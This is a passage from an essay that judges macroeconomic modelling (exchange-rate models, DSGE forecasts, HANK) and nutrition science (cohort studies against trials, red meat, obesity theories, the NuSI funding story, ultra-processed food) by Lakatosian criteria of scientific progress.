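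Meese and Rogoff also gave the models a large advantage. The models explain exchange rates using variables such as interest rates and national income, and they supplied the actual later values of these variables instead of having the models forecast them. The test was therefore close to a test of conditional prediction, and the models still lost. The table shows typical errors at twelve months, in approximate percent, for a variant that used price levels instead of money supplies.

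| Exchange rate | Random walk | Best of the three models | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dollar/mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | −0.38 |
| dollar/yen | 18.31 | 20.55 | −0.26 |
| dollar/pound | 9.96 | 12.28 | −0.52 |
| dollar against a basket of currencies | 8.65 | 9.45 | −0.19 |

Meese and Rogoff tried other measures of money, estimation methods and ways to represent expected inflation. A few combinations beat the random walk slightly for one currency at one horizon, which is about what one would expect from trying so many.

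Engel, Mark and West defended the models in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*. They argued that beating a random walk is too strict a test, because the theories themselves imply that exchange rates should be hard to forecast, and proposed other tests, such as how currencies respond to economic news. Their argument is reasonable for forecasts, but it explains less about why the models failed even when they used the actual later values of their inputs.

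The second reply is more interesting because it offers new evidence. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, find that a fairly standard model accounts for 25 to 40 percent of the monthly changes in the dollar against seven currencies from 1999 to 2023. The same model fits data from the 1970s and 1980s badly. They attribute the improvement to inflation targeting, under which central banks reliably raise interest rates when inflation rises. Without that policy, they argue, currencies can move simply because traders expect them to.

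This change to the protective belt has testable consequences. The fit should improve when central banks change their behavior, and Engel and Wu estimate that it did. If traders trust the central bank, a currency should also rise on news of unexpectedly high inflation, because traders expect higher interest rates. Engel and Wu found that this reaction grew stronger outside the United States.

Engel and Wu's results still call for some caution. Their model includes measures of global financial stress, which economists took up after noticing, since 2000, that the dollar rises in bad times. Their out-of-sample test allows for noise from estimating a model's parameters, so a model can pass it without having smaller errors than the random walk. They also treat the yen and the Swiss franc as special cases, citing long deflation, heavy central bank intervention and the currencies' status as safe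 havens. Meehl's warning about gerrymandering applies to these exceptions, but Engel and Wu do name the factors they think interfered, so others can check whether any currency with those features behaves the same way.

### Growth and inflation before 2008

Central banks began using DSGE models for forecasting after Smets and Wouters reported that their model forecast better than purely statistical ones. Edge and Gürkaynak tested this claim using only the data that forecasters had at the time. They re-estimated the model for each forecast date from January 1992 to the end of 2004 and compared its forecasts with those of a statistical model and of the Federal Reserve's staff, who combine models with judgment.

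The DSGE model usually had the smallest errors of the three, and economists had taken results like this as a vindication. But Edge and Gürkaynak also asked how much of the actual variation the forecasts captured. For inflation the answer was very little:

| Inflation forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter | Three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 13% | 0% | 2% |
| Statistical model | 17% | 3% | 4% |
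| Federal Reserve staff | 48% | 8% | 2% |

The DSGE model captured less than 10 percent of the variation in economic growth at every horizon. Its 95 percent range for inflation six quarters ahead was 3.6 percentage points wide, which is of little use to a central bank that wants to keep inflation near 2 percent.

A constant forecast did about as well as all three methods, and often better. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the constant was the average over the same period, which nobody could have known in 1992. The DSGE model usually beat a random walk, but a program that can barely match a constant has shown little forecasting skill.

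Edge and Gürkaynak argued that even a correct model forecasts poorly when monetary policy is successful. If a central bank sees inflation heading above its target, it raises interest rates until its own forecast is back on target. The remaining deviations are ones it couldn't foresee, so other forecasters with the same information can't foresee them either. Edge and Gürkaynak concluded that forecasts from the mid-1980s to 2007, when the American economy was unusually calm, are a bad way to judge models. The explanation is plausible, and Christina and David Romer had found that the Federal Reserve's staff forecast inflation very well in earlier decades, when inflation swung widely. But it isn't evidence for the model, because a worthless model would have forecast poorly too.

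### The crisis of 2008

The financial crisis ended the calm and gave forecasters large changes to predict. In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia expected American output to shrink at an annual rate of 2.9 percent that quarter. Current estimates put the decline at more than 8 percent. Edge and Gürkaynak found that forecasters who used judgment adjusted to the recession faster than the models did.

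The Smets–Wouters model had no banks or credit markets that could fail. According to *Core models in macroeconomics*, Jean-Claude Trichet, then head of the European Central Bank, complained that policymakers had to rely on history instead of macroeconomic theory. The economist Paul Krugman said that central banks often went back to IS-LM, a simple Keynesian framework from the 1930s that researchers no longer took seriously. Krugman also used IS-LM to argue, correctly, that inflation would stay low while interest rates were near zero. The Federal Reserve more than quadrupled the supply of central bank money between 2008 and 2014, and in 2010 a group of prominent economists and investors publicly warned of inflation.

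Defenders of DSGE models have one good result from this period. In 2015 Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide estimated a version with credit markets, based on ideas published in the 1990s, on data up to the third quarter of 2008. When they added the jump in financial stress that followed, the model predicted a sharp recession with only a modest fall in inflation. Both happened, and the second had puzzled economists who expected inflation to collapse. Del Negro and his colleagues did not use these outcomes to set the model's parameters. However, they chose this version from many after they knew how the crisis had gone, and the model did not predict the financial stress itself.

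### Inflation after the pandemic

In May 2021 the Bank of England forecast inflation of about 2.5 percent at the end of that year, but actual inflation was 5.4 percent. In February 2022 the Bank forecast a peak of about 7.25 percent. Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks later, energy prices soared, and inflation eventually reached 11.1 percent, as the Economics Observatory notes.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank's forecasting record since 2015 with those of six other central banks. The Bank's forecasts had become significantly less accurate, but the other banks' forecasts had worsened by a comparable amount. He concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable, given the pandemic,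 the war in Ukraine and the disruption of supply chains.

This comparison helps in judging the Bank but much less in judging macroeconomics. If all seven central banks rely on similar ideas, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and Bernanke acknowledged that any deficiencies were common to central banks in general. He also criticized COMPASS, the DSGE model at the center of the Bank's forecasts, and advised the Bank to replace or thoroughly revamp it. Staff had been using their judgment to "paper over problems with the models", which may have made them slower to notice that the economy had changed. In Lakatos's terms these changes were ad hoc, since staff adjusted the forecasts without learning anything about the theory. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, thought the report was diplomatic about "deep-seated failings" and pointed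 out a few more.

Bernanke recommended that staff regularly split past forecast errors into the parts due to judgment, assumptions about things like energy prices, and other causes. This would help outsiders judge the theory behind a model. If the model forecasts inflation well when given the actual energy prices, the war is a good excuse for its errors. If it still fails, the theory is in the same position as the exchange rate models of the 1970s.

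Forecasts made directly with a DSGE model did not do well in these years either. In June 2022, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used theirs to forecast that the American economy would shrink in both 2022 and 2023. They put the chance that annual growth would stay positive for the next ten quarters at only about 10 percent. It did stay positive, and the economy grew by more than 3 percent during 2023. One such miss doesn't refute the model, since events with a 10 percent chance do happen, but it adds to a weak record.

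The Bank of England's more recent forecasts were better at short range. In February 2025 the Bank forecast inflation of 3.7 percent for the third quarter of that year, and the actual figure was 3.8 percent. But three months earlier, it had forecast about 2.75 percent for the second half of 2025. Economists still forecast inflation well mainly when its causes are already visible, such as announced increases in household bills.

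### The charge of degeneration

The economist Paul Romer wrote in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016) that the field had gone backward for more than three decades. He objected most to the shocks that economists use to explain fluctuations in the economy. He compared them to phlogiston, the imaginary substance that chemists once used to explain fire, because economists often infer a shock from the same fluctuations it is supposed to explain.

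The Smets–Wouters model has seven kinds of shock and seven data series, so some combination of shocks can reproduce almost any history of the economy exactly. An economist can always report afterwards that a recession came from, say, a shock to people's willingness to invest. By Mayo's standard, such an explanation doesn't test the model, because the model would have accounted for the opposite outcome just as well. Romer also argued that modelers can't tell from the data alone which variable affects which, and that they settle the question with assumptions that readers can hardly see, let alone check.

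In *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* (2018), Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, argued that the program's models left out what economists had learned about credit, imperfect information and how people actually behave. He thought the models might describe small fluctuations in normal times but were least useful in deep downturns, which do most of the damage. Storm's *Cordon of Conformity* (2021) opposes even the attempts to rebuild macroeconomics around improved DSGE models.

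Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt answered the critics in *On DSGE Models* (2018). They admitted that the models had failed to warn of the crisis, but said that economists of all kinds had missed how fragile the lightly regulated parts of the financial system had become. Modelers had seen little reason to include finance until after the crisis, because earlier postwar American recessions hadn't seemed to come from it. Their main argument is that nobody can experiment on a national economy, so anyone comparing policies has to use some model, and it is better to state its assumptions openly.

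Defenders of DSGE models are right that policymakers need conditional predictions, and that a critic who recommends a policy also relies on some theory. But the need for a model doesn't show that DSGE models are good ones. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Matching the moment but missing the point* points out that most critics agree with the defenders that models should include time, uncertainty and the links between markets, but object to the restrictions on how economists may model these. A more useful question for a Lakatosian is whether the changes made to DSGE models since 2008 have predicted anything new.

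### Unequal households as a test

The most important of these changes concerns households. The older DSGE models represent all households with a single typical one. It has savings and plans far ahead, so it spends very little of an unexpected payment right away. When interest rates fall, it spends more because saving earns less.

Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante replaced this household with many different ones in *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (2018). (HANK stands for "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian".) Their households have uncertain incomes and hold both money they can spend at once and assets, such as houses, that are costly to sell. Many have little money available to spend, even if they own a house, so they spend much of any extra income as soon as it arrives.

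The authors knew from earlier studies that many people spend a windfall quickly, so reproducing this fact counts little in the model's favor. But the model also has implications that they did not build in. People's direct reaction to a lower interest rate accounts for nearly all of a rate cut's effect on consumption in the older models, but only about a fifth in the new one. The rest comes indirectly, when some people spend more, firms hire more workers, and those workers spend their wages. The effect of a cut also depends heavily on what the government does with the money it saves on interest, which matters much less in the older models.

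This makes the change theoretically progressive, and other economists have since tested parts of it. Martin Holm, Pascal Paul and Andreas Tischbirek (2021) used records covering all households in Norway and found that the indirect effects of interest rate changes outweigh the direct ones, although only after a delay. Households with little ready money responded strongly, as the theory implies, but so did those with a lot of it. Christian Bayer, Benjamin Born and Ralph Luetticke estimated a similar model on data for the whole American economy. The model broadly reproduced how inequality had changed, which counts as a success under use-novelty because they had not used data on inequality to estimate it.

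*Estimating HANK for Central Banks* (Sushant Acharya and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from the model of Bayer and colleagues with those from the 2007 model of Smets and Wouters, using data that had not been used to estimate either model. The newer model was notably worse at forecasting economic activity, including consumption, the part that Bayer and colleagues had changed. This doesn't cancel the Norwegian result, since predicting the effects of a policy is a different task from forecasting next year's growth. But the new model did not meet Lakatos's requirement that a successor keep everything its predecessor got right.

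### Better causal estimates

Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson argue in *Identification in Macroeconomics* (2018) that economists have made progress by getting better at measuring causal effects, and can use these measurements to decide between theories even if nobody can forecast a recession.

In 2001, the American government mailed tax rebate checks to households over several weeks, in an order that depended on digits in people's Social Security numbers. Those digits have nothing to do with income or spending habits, so economists could compare households that had received a check with households still waiting for one. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles found that people spent 20 to 40 percent of the money on everyday goods and services within three months.

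Later estimates were smaller, as they usually are. Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess (2024) found flaws in a common statistical method. With a corrected method, they estimated that households spent only 8 to 11 percent of a similar rebate in the first quarter, about half the figure modelers had been using. Unlike the effects of candidate genes on depression, this effect has stayed well above zero, and it is still far higher than the roughly 1 percent or less that the typical household in the older models would spend. The models with unequal households therefore fit the evidence less well than they once seemed to, but still better than their predecessors do.

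Economists still need theory to use causal estimates, because they usually obtain the estimates from parts of an economy and want to know about the whole. Nakamura and Steinsson compared American states that received different amounts of military spending and found that an extra dollar in one state raised its output by about $1.50 relative to other states. An extra dollar spent across the whole country could have a different effect, since the central bank might raise interest rates in response and everyone would eventually face higher taxes. The effects of interest rates and taxes cancel out in a comparison between states, because the states share a currency and a federal government. To get from the local figure to the national one, an economist needs a model, often a DSGE model.

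### A verdict on each criterion

The DSGE program passes the test of making new predictions, though only narrowly for most of its history. Many changes before 2008 fitted the models to known facts about booms and slumps. Adding unequal households, a step that followed from the program's own plan, produced real predictions about how interest rates work.

**Confirmed predictions.** Some of the newer predictions have held up, and Lakatos required only occasional confirmation. But the evidence comes from a few studies, one of them in a small country with unusually good records. The field's most impressive novel prediction, made by Friedman and Phelps, predates the program.

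Macroeconomics has a poor forecasting record. DSGE models have forecast about as well as their rivals, and none of them has shown much skill beyond the current quarter. Macroeconomic forecasts have not improved the way weather forecasts have, which reach about a day further ahead with each decade.

**Conditional predictions** are the program's main purpose, so they should count most in judging it, but researchers have tested them least. The rebate studies and the Norwegian records show that such tests are possible. A central bank could add more with little effort by rerunning its old forecasts with the energy prices and tax changes that actually occurred.

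**Accumulation.** Macroeconomics has clearly accumulated methods and some measurements. It is harder to name results about the whole economy that all sides now rely on. After 2008, some policymakers went back to a framework from the 1930s, which suggests that later work had not absorbed everything useful in it.

No rival to DSGE modeling has done clearly better at both forecasting and comparing policies, so on Lakatos's account it would be premature to reject the program. Funders who want better forecasts have little reason to pay for larger DSGE models. The case is stronger for funding models with unequal households, and the causal studies that could prove them wrong, if the goal is to learn what a policy would do.

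## Nutrition science judged by these criteria

Nutrition scientists, unlike macroeconomists, can run experiments on what they study. But heart disease and cancer take decades to develop, and few volunteers will follow an assigned diet for that long. Most evidence about diet and disease therefore comes from cohort studies, in which researchers ask thousands of people what they eat and record who later gets sick. Sometimes other researchers test the same question in a randomized trial. The cohort result then serves as a prediction, and the trial shows whether it was right.

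Nutrition science also includes a long dispute about why people become obese. This dispute needs a separate verdict because its theories have different cores and researchers can test them in weeks.

### Predicting disease from what people eat

The hard core of the observational program is that researchers can learn how diet affects disease by comparing people who eat differently, once they have adjusted for factors such as smoking, income and exercise. The protective belt includes assumptions about how accurately people report what they eat and which other factors need adjusting for. The main rival explanation for the differences in disease is confounding. People who eat a lot of vegetables also tend to smoke less and see doctors more, and researchers can't adjust for differences they didn't measure.

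The program's best success is the use of folic acid to prevent neural tube defects such as spina bifida. Researchers had noticed that women whose babies had these defects tended to have low levels of folate, a B vitamin. In a trial published in 1991, folic acid, the synthetic form of folate, prevented about 72 percent of recurrences among women who had already had an affected pregnancy. The United States required manufacturers to add folic acid to enriched grain products from 1998, and the number of affected births fell by about a quarter.

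Research on trans fats, which form when manufacturers partly harden vegetable oils, is a different kind of success because it relies on agreement between short experiments and long cohort studies. A 1990 feeding trial showed that trans fats raise harmful cholesterol and lower the protective kind. In 1993 researchers reported that American nurses who ate the most trans fats had about 50 percent more heart disease than those who ate the least. Nobody has confirmed the link in a trial with heart attacks as the outcome, because such a trial would be unethical.

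The worst failure involves beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots. People who ate more of it, or had more in their blood, had less lung cancer, and its ability to neutralize damaging molecules was a plausible explanation. Two large trials tested it in pill form. In the ATBC trial, 29,133 Finnish men who smoked took beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or neither, and those who took beta-carotene got 18 percent more lung cancer than those who didn't. In CARET, an American trial of about 18,000 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers, a combination of beta-carotene and vitamin A raised lung cancer by 28 percent, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

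Vitamin E followed a similar course with less harm. Tatsioni (2007) describes two cohort studies from 1993 in which people who took it had roughly 40 percent fewer cardiovascular events. Later trials found no such benefit, but by then the two papers were already accumulating citations, and each eventually received more than 1,200.

Defenders of the observational program can say that the trials used the wrong dose, started too late in life, or tested a pill instead of a food. *How reliable are randomised controlled trials for studying the relationship between diet* goes through such cases and questions the trials as well as the cohort studies. These replies are often reasonable. But many people wanted to recommend pills on the strength of the cohort studies. And a defender who blames the dose should be able to say which dose would work.

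### How often trials agree with cohort studies

Individual cases can support either side, so several groups have tried to score the whole record. In 2011 Stanley Young and Alan Karr collected 52 claims from observational studies that researchers had later tested in randomized trials. *Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?* (Young and Miller, 2014) reports that the trials confirmed none of the 52 claims, and that for five they found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

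Ten years later, Schwingshackl, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) reached a much more favorable conclusion. They matched 97 pooled results from trials with pooled results from cohort studies on the same food or nutrient and the same outcome. For the 71 pairs with a yes-or-no outcome, they divided the trials' risk ratio by the cohort studies' risk ratio. (A risk ratio of 0.90 means 10 percent less disease.) Perfect agreement gives 1, and risk ratios of 0.95 from trials and 0.90 from cohort studies give 1.06. The average was 1.09, a small difference.

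Part of the disagreement comes from how the claims were selected. Young and Karr took theirs from 12 articles in prominent journals, mostly about large trials of vitamins and minerals. Editors of prominent journals like to publish trials that overturn a famous claim. The 52 claims were also not independent, because each trial tested several of them, and a pill that does nothing will fail on every outcome. Schwingshackl and colleagues started with reviews by Cochrane, which pools trial results, and looked for matching cohort studies. This brought in many questions that were less famous.

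The other part is whether both kinds of study looked at the same exposure. *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 82 new pairs, each taken from a single review. The table gives the average ratios and the range in which a new pair's ratio would probably fall.

| What the trials and cohort studies compared | 2021 | 2024 |
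|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 1.09 (0.81 to 1.46) | 1.04 (0.77 to 1.41) |
| diet in both | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.07) | 0.93 (0.62 to 1.39) |
| supplements in both | 1.08 (0.95 to 1.23) | 1.07 (0.79 to 1.44) |
| supplements in trials, blood levels in cohort studies | 1.29 (0.94 to 1.77) | 1.20 (0.90 to 1.60) |

Agreement was worst when trials gave people a supplement and cohort studies measured blood levels of the nutrient. This makes sense because people with little vitamin D in their blood may already be ill and rarely go outdoors, while many volunteers in vitamin D trials already have enough. The very close agreement on diet in 2021 is less convincing because the range was much wider in the 2024 sample. Most of the diet trials also relied on advice, and the reviews mostly didn't check whether people had followed it.

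Large errors in both directions can average out to near 1. Suppose cohort studies find that a food lowers the risk of a disease by 20 percent, a risk ratio of 0.80. Multiplying this by the range for all pairs in 2021 gives 0.65 to 1.17, so trials might show anything from a 35 percent reduction to a 17 percent increase. For fiber and colorectal cancer, the trials' risk ratio was about three times the cohort studies', though that estimate was very imprecise.

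The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of claims. Stadelmaier and colleagues also counted a pair as concordant only if both results were significant in the same direction, or both were close to no effect with little uncertainty. Only 15 of 79 pairs (19 percent) passed, even though the average ratio of 1.04 from the same data suggests excellent agreement. The strict count is somewhat unfair to cohort studies, since many of the trials were too small to give a clear answer.

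Neither figure shows predictive skill, because neither is compared with a baseline. The obvious baseline is a forecast that the food or nutrient has no effect. Most effects in cohort studies are small, so this forecast would also be close to the trial results most of the time. In the 2021 comparison, the trials' risk ratios were on average 12 percent higher where cohort studies found a benefit, and 11 percent lower where they found harm or no effect. In both cases, the trials were closer to no effect. Some of this shrinkage is expected with any noisy estimate, but raising a typical cohort risk ratio of 0.90 by 12 percent removes the whole effect.

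In *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025) matched 64 single trials with the most similar single cohort study, and the average ratio between their results was 1.00. Their figures also allow a rough test against chance. Among the 54 pairs with a yes-or-no outcome, 38 trials and 40 cohort studies found a lower risk. The two results pointed the same way in 32 pairs, which is about how many would do so if the results were unrelated, because most results of both kinds were favorable. The average of 1.00 is therefore no evidence that cohort studies can tell helpful diets from useless ones. This doesn't show that cohort studies are worthless, because single trials are noisy and the direction of a tiny effect is close to random.

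The observational program therefore has a few important successes, but it has shown little skill with the small effects that most of its papers study. Larger samples exposed the mistakes in candidate-gene research, but they won't remove confounding from observational nutrition studies.

### Red meat, analyzed 1,208 ways

Researchers also have a lot of freedom in how they analyze a cohort. *Variations in the results of nutritional epidemiology studies due to analytic flexibility* (Wang, Pitre and colleagues, 2023) reports 70 different methods of analysis in 15 publications on whether unprocessed red meat shortens people's lives. Researchers used different statistical models, adjusted for different factors, and either treated meat intake as a continuous quantity or sorted people into groups by how much they ate.

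Wang and colleagues then listed the defensible combinations of these choices and ran 1,208 of them on one American health survey of 10,661 people. The median hazard ratio, which compares death rates, was 0.94, meaning slightly fewer deaths among people who ate more red meat. About 36 percent of the analyses gave a ratio of 1 or more. Only 48 were statistically significant, of which 40 suggested that red meat protects people and eight that it harms them. The published version, *Grilling the data* (2024), has the same results. According to MDedge's *Is Red Meat Healthy?*, the ratios ranged from 0.51 to 1.75, so a team could have reported that red meat nearly halves the death rate or that it raises it by three-quarters.

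This is good evidence that a single published analysis of such data is not a severe test, since a team that can choose among 1,208 analyses after seeing the data will probably find one that agrees with its claim. It is much weaker evidence that red meat is harmless. *Meat consumption and mortality* followed 448,568 Europeans and found 14 percent higher mortality among people who ate the most red meat than those who ate little. Wang and colleagues used a survey about 42 times smaller, which could easily miss an effect of that size, and luck accounts for more of the spread in their results than it would in a large cohort. However, after the European researchers corrected for errors in reported diets, the association remained significant only for processed meat.

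### Two theories of obesity

According to the energy balance model, the conventional view, people gain fat because they take in more energy than they use. In its current version, they overeat because cheap, convenient, energy-dense food overwhelms the signals by which the brain controls appetite. In the rival carbohydrate-insulin model, cause and effect are reversed, and people overeat because they are getting fatter. On this account, processed carbohydrates raise insulin, a hormone that directs energy into fat tissue. That leaves less energy for the rest of the body, so people get hungry and burn less.

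Both sides accept that stored energy equals energy eaten minus energy used. *Carbohydrate-insulin model*, which argues for the newer theory, says that this is a law of physics and doesn't explain why anyone gains weight. That is correct, so the energy balance model gets no credit for the equation. David Ludwig, a Harvard researcher, is the carbohydrate-insulin model's leading scientific advocate. In *Competing paradigms of obesity pathogenesis* (2022), he and his colleagues complain that the energy balance model is stated too loosely to test properly.

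The two models disagree about one measurable quantity, energy expenditure, when people replace carbohydrates with fat but keep calories and protein the same. Friedman and Appel (2019) set out the rival predictions in *Energy expenditure and body composition changes after an isocaloric ketogenic diet*. Under the carbohydrate-insulin model, insulin should fall, the body should release and burn more fat, and energy expenditure should rise, whereas under the energy balance model expenditure should hardly change.

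### The metabolic ward study

The Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI), a nonprofit co-founded by the journalist Gary Taubes, paid for a test of the carbohydrate-insulin model, which Taubes favored. NuSI recruited a skeptic to lead the test, Kevin Hall of the US National Institutes of Health, whose mathematical model of metabolism predicted only a tiny effect.

Seventeen overweight or obese men lived in hospital wards for eight weeks. For the first four weeks they ate a diet with half its calories from carbohydrate. For the next four they ate a ketogenic diet, with 5 percent of calories from carbohydrate and 80 percent from fat. They spent two days a week in sealed chambers that measured how much energy they burned. The researchers had specified in advance that they would compare the last two chamber days on each diet, and that a difference below 150 calories a day would not matter physiologically.

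In *Mystery or method?*, Hall (2019) reports that participants burned 2,650 calories a day on the ketogenic diet and 2,617 on the other, a difference of 33. The margin of error was roughly 50 calories either way, so a true difference of 150 is very unlikely on this measure. Expenditure rose by about 100 calories after the switch, then the increase faded. Hall said that this study and an earlier one of his "basically falsify" the model.

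A second measurement complicated matters. The men also drank water labeled with heavy isotopes, and the rate at which these leave the body shows how much carbon dioxide a person produces, from which researchers estimate energy use. By this method, expenditure over the last two weeks of each diet was 151 calories a day higher on the ketogenic diet. Friedman, who worked for NuSI, and Appel noted that the men had spent four of those 14 days in the chambers, where the difference was only 21. The other ten days must then account for the rest:

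(14 × 151 − 4 × 21) / 10 = 203 calories a day

The figure was 283 when the analysis included a man whom Hall had excluded. Friedman and Appel suggested that the diet's effect appears only when people live outside a chamber.

Hall replied that one can't convert carbon dioxide into calories without knowing what mix of fuel the body is burning, and that Friedman and Appel had used the mix from the chamber days. With an adjusted mix, the difference outside the chambers was 185 calories and no longer statistically significant. Two men accounted for most of it. One of them had apparently burned 821 calories a day more than he ate. At Hall's figure of 5,725 calories per kilogram of body weight, he should have lost about 2 kilograms in two weeks. Hall found that he had gained slightly, while Friedman and Appel, using slightly different dates, found that he had lost half a kilogram. Either way, the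 measurement looks wrong. Without these two men, the difference fell to 59 calories.

Hall's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but not as clearly as he suggests. He dropped the two men after seeing the data, and removing people with implausibly high readings will lower an average whatever the true value is. The isotope results are best treated as inconclusive. The carbohydrate-insulin model's prediction failed on the remaining outcome, which everyone had specified beforehand.

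Taubes also objected that the men lost weight even on the first diet, which was supposed to keep their weight stable, and that there was no randomization or control group. The weight loss was a real problem that nobody could have known about in advance, but everyone had accepted a design with no control group.

### DIETFITS and the replies

NuSI also supported a much larger trial at Stanford, called DIETFITS, in which about 600 overweight or obese people followed either a low-fat or a low-carbohydrate diet for a year. The low-fat group lost about 5.3 kilograms on average and the low-carbohydrate group about 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also tested whether people who secrete a lot of insulin do better on fewer carbohydrates, as one would expect from the carbohydrate-insulin model, and found no meaningful relationship. But the researchers had told both groups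 to avoid sugar and refined flour, so the trial was a weaker test of *processed* carbohydrates, which are the main cause of weight gain according to the model.

Ludwig's main reply to the short studies is that the body needs two or three weeks to adapt to a low-carbohydrate diet. This change to the protective belt is not ad hoc, because it predicts that longer studies will show higher energy expenditure. *Implication of lipid turnover for the control of energy balance* cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies in which expenditure fell in the shorter ones and rose in those longer than 17 days. Most of those results were already public, so the analysis can't count as confirmation of a new prediction. A 2018 trial by Cara Ebbeling, Ludwig and colleagues, also supported by NuSI, is better evidence. Over 20 weeks, people who had recently lost weight burned about 200 calories a day more on a low-carbohydrate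 diet than on a high-carbohydrate one.

Two things weaken this success. First, Ebbeling and Ludwig's trial relied on the isotope method, and Hall and colleagues objected that much of the energy it recorded was unaccounted for, as in the ward study. Second, if adaptation were the explanation, the extra expenditure measured in the ward study's chambers should have grown over the four weeks, but it shrank, although insulin and fuel use had settled within the first week. An earlier trial by Ebbeling found a difference of about 300 calories, but *Ketogenic Diet and Weight Loss* shows that its very-low-carbohydrate diet got 30 percent of its energy from protein, compared with 20 percent for the low-fat diet, and the body uses extra energy to process protein.

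Ludwig and colleagues also stress hunger, about which the theory makes another testable claim. Hall let 20 people eat as much as they liked for two weeks on a low-fat, high-carbohydrate diet and two weeks on a ketogenic one. They ate nearly 700 fewer calories a day on the high-carbohydrate diet, even though it raised their insulin more. *A numerical and analytical evaluation of the consistency of the energy balance model* objects that the second diet began as soon as the first ended, so effects of the first may have carried over. Researchers can test that objection by leaving a gap between the diets. The trial still doesn't vindicate the energy balance model in general, because the diets differed in much besides carbohydrate, including that the low-fat one was plant-based and the ketogenic one was animal-based.

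Overall, the carbohydrate-insulin program is theoretically progressive, since Ludwig and others keep deriving testable claims from it. But its confirmations are few, depend heavily on one disputed method, and fall well short of the record that Meehl required for defending a theory after a failed test. Hall's mathematical model predicted the small effect in the ward study, which is a modest success for the energy balance program, since many people with no theory would also have guessed that the effect would be small.

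### What happened to the funder

KCUR (2012) reported that John Arnold, a former natural gas trader, became interested in nutrition after hearing Taubes on a podcast. His foundation thought dietary advice did not rest on rigorous science and that good studies were too expensive for the usual funders. In its introduction for donors, NuSI promised experiments that would "unambiguously resolve the relationship between diet, obesity and chronic disease". It also planned to pay independent researchers to replicate surprising findings.

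WIRED's *The Struggles of a $40 Million Nutrition Science Crusade* (2018) describes what followed. The foundation gave $4.7 million in 2012 and committed another $35.5 million over five years. NuSI hoped to raise $190 million more and to help cut American obesity by more than half by 2025. It hired researchers who disagreed with its founders and gave up control over their conclusions. When Hall presented the ward results in September 2014, NuSI criticized them extensively, and the two sides spent the next year arguing over the follow-up study. Peter Attia, the other co-founder, left at the end of 2015. Hall resigned from the project in January 2016, and by the end of that summer the foundation had decided not to pay for the follow-up. It ended up paying about $14 million less than it had committed.

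Taubes denies that NuSI ever threatened the researchers' academic freedom. The obesity researcher Stephan Guyenet, who spoke with both Attia and Hall, gives a mixed account in *A more complete picture of the collapse of NuSI*. NuSI had originally agreed to choose the topics and not interfere in the research. Attia described its later involvement as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents design a study together, but that idea came up only after the unfavorable result. Guyenet also thinks NuSI collapsed partly because it had lost Attia, its best fundraiser.

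The foundation was right to fund a test of a clear disagreement, and the test produced an informative answer for about $5 million. The two sides had also sensibly agreed on a threshold for a meaningful effect, but apparently not on what each would conclude if the effect fell below it, so they ended up arguing about the study without settling their disagreement about obesity. The foundation later gave Ludwig $12 million to complete the study that Hall's group had been set up to do. That grant was defensible because Ludwig's adaptation hypothesis made a new prediction, but it put the theory's chief advocate in charge of testing it.

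### Ultra-processed food

Hall turned to another possible cause of overeating, ultra-processed foods. These are industrial products made largely from ingredients that home cooks rarely use, such as protein isolates, emulsifiers and flavorings. In cohort studies, people who eat more of them have more chronic disease, but these people also differ from others in many other ways, and the foods tend to be high in sugar, fat and salt. If only nutrients matter, processing should make no difference when the nutrients are the same.

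In 2019 Hall tested this on 20 adults, who spent two weeks on each of two diets and ate as much as they liked. The meals offered were matched for calories, sugar, fat, fiber and salt. People ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained weight, while they lost weight on the unprocessed one. The prediction succeeded, and it was novel because the nutrients-only view gave no reason to expect this difference. A Japanese trial with nine men found an even larger difference of about 800 calories, but *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (2026) notes that the diets in that trial differed a lot in fiber. It also criticizes Hall's trial for comparing very different dishes, such as ravioli and baked cod.

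A longer trial found a smaller effect. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025) reports on 55 adults in England who received two eight-week diets in random order, both following official British dietary advice. People lost 2.06 percent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 percent on the ultra-processed one. For someone who weighs 90 kilograms, that difference is about 0.9 kilograms over eight weeks, or on the order of 100 calories a day. Processing still mattered, but people lost weight on both diets, so whether a diet is ultra-processed is by itself a poor guide to whether someone will gain weight on it.

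The remaining evidence is thin. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (2026) covers nine trials but does not pool them because their methods and flaws differ so much. In one trial of pregnant women, 40 percent had dropped out by the final weighing, and those advised to eat less ultra-processed food had not done so, which meant the trial could not test the effect of eating less of it. Few groups can run studies in a ward, and Hall left the National Institutes of Health in April 2025. *NIH Nutrition Research Takes it on the Chin* quotes his complaint of "censorship in the reporting of our research".

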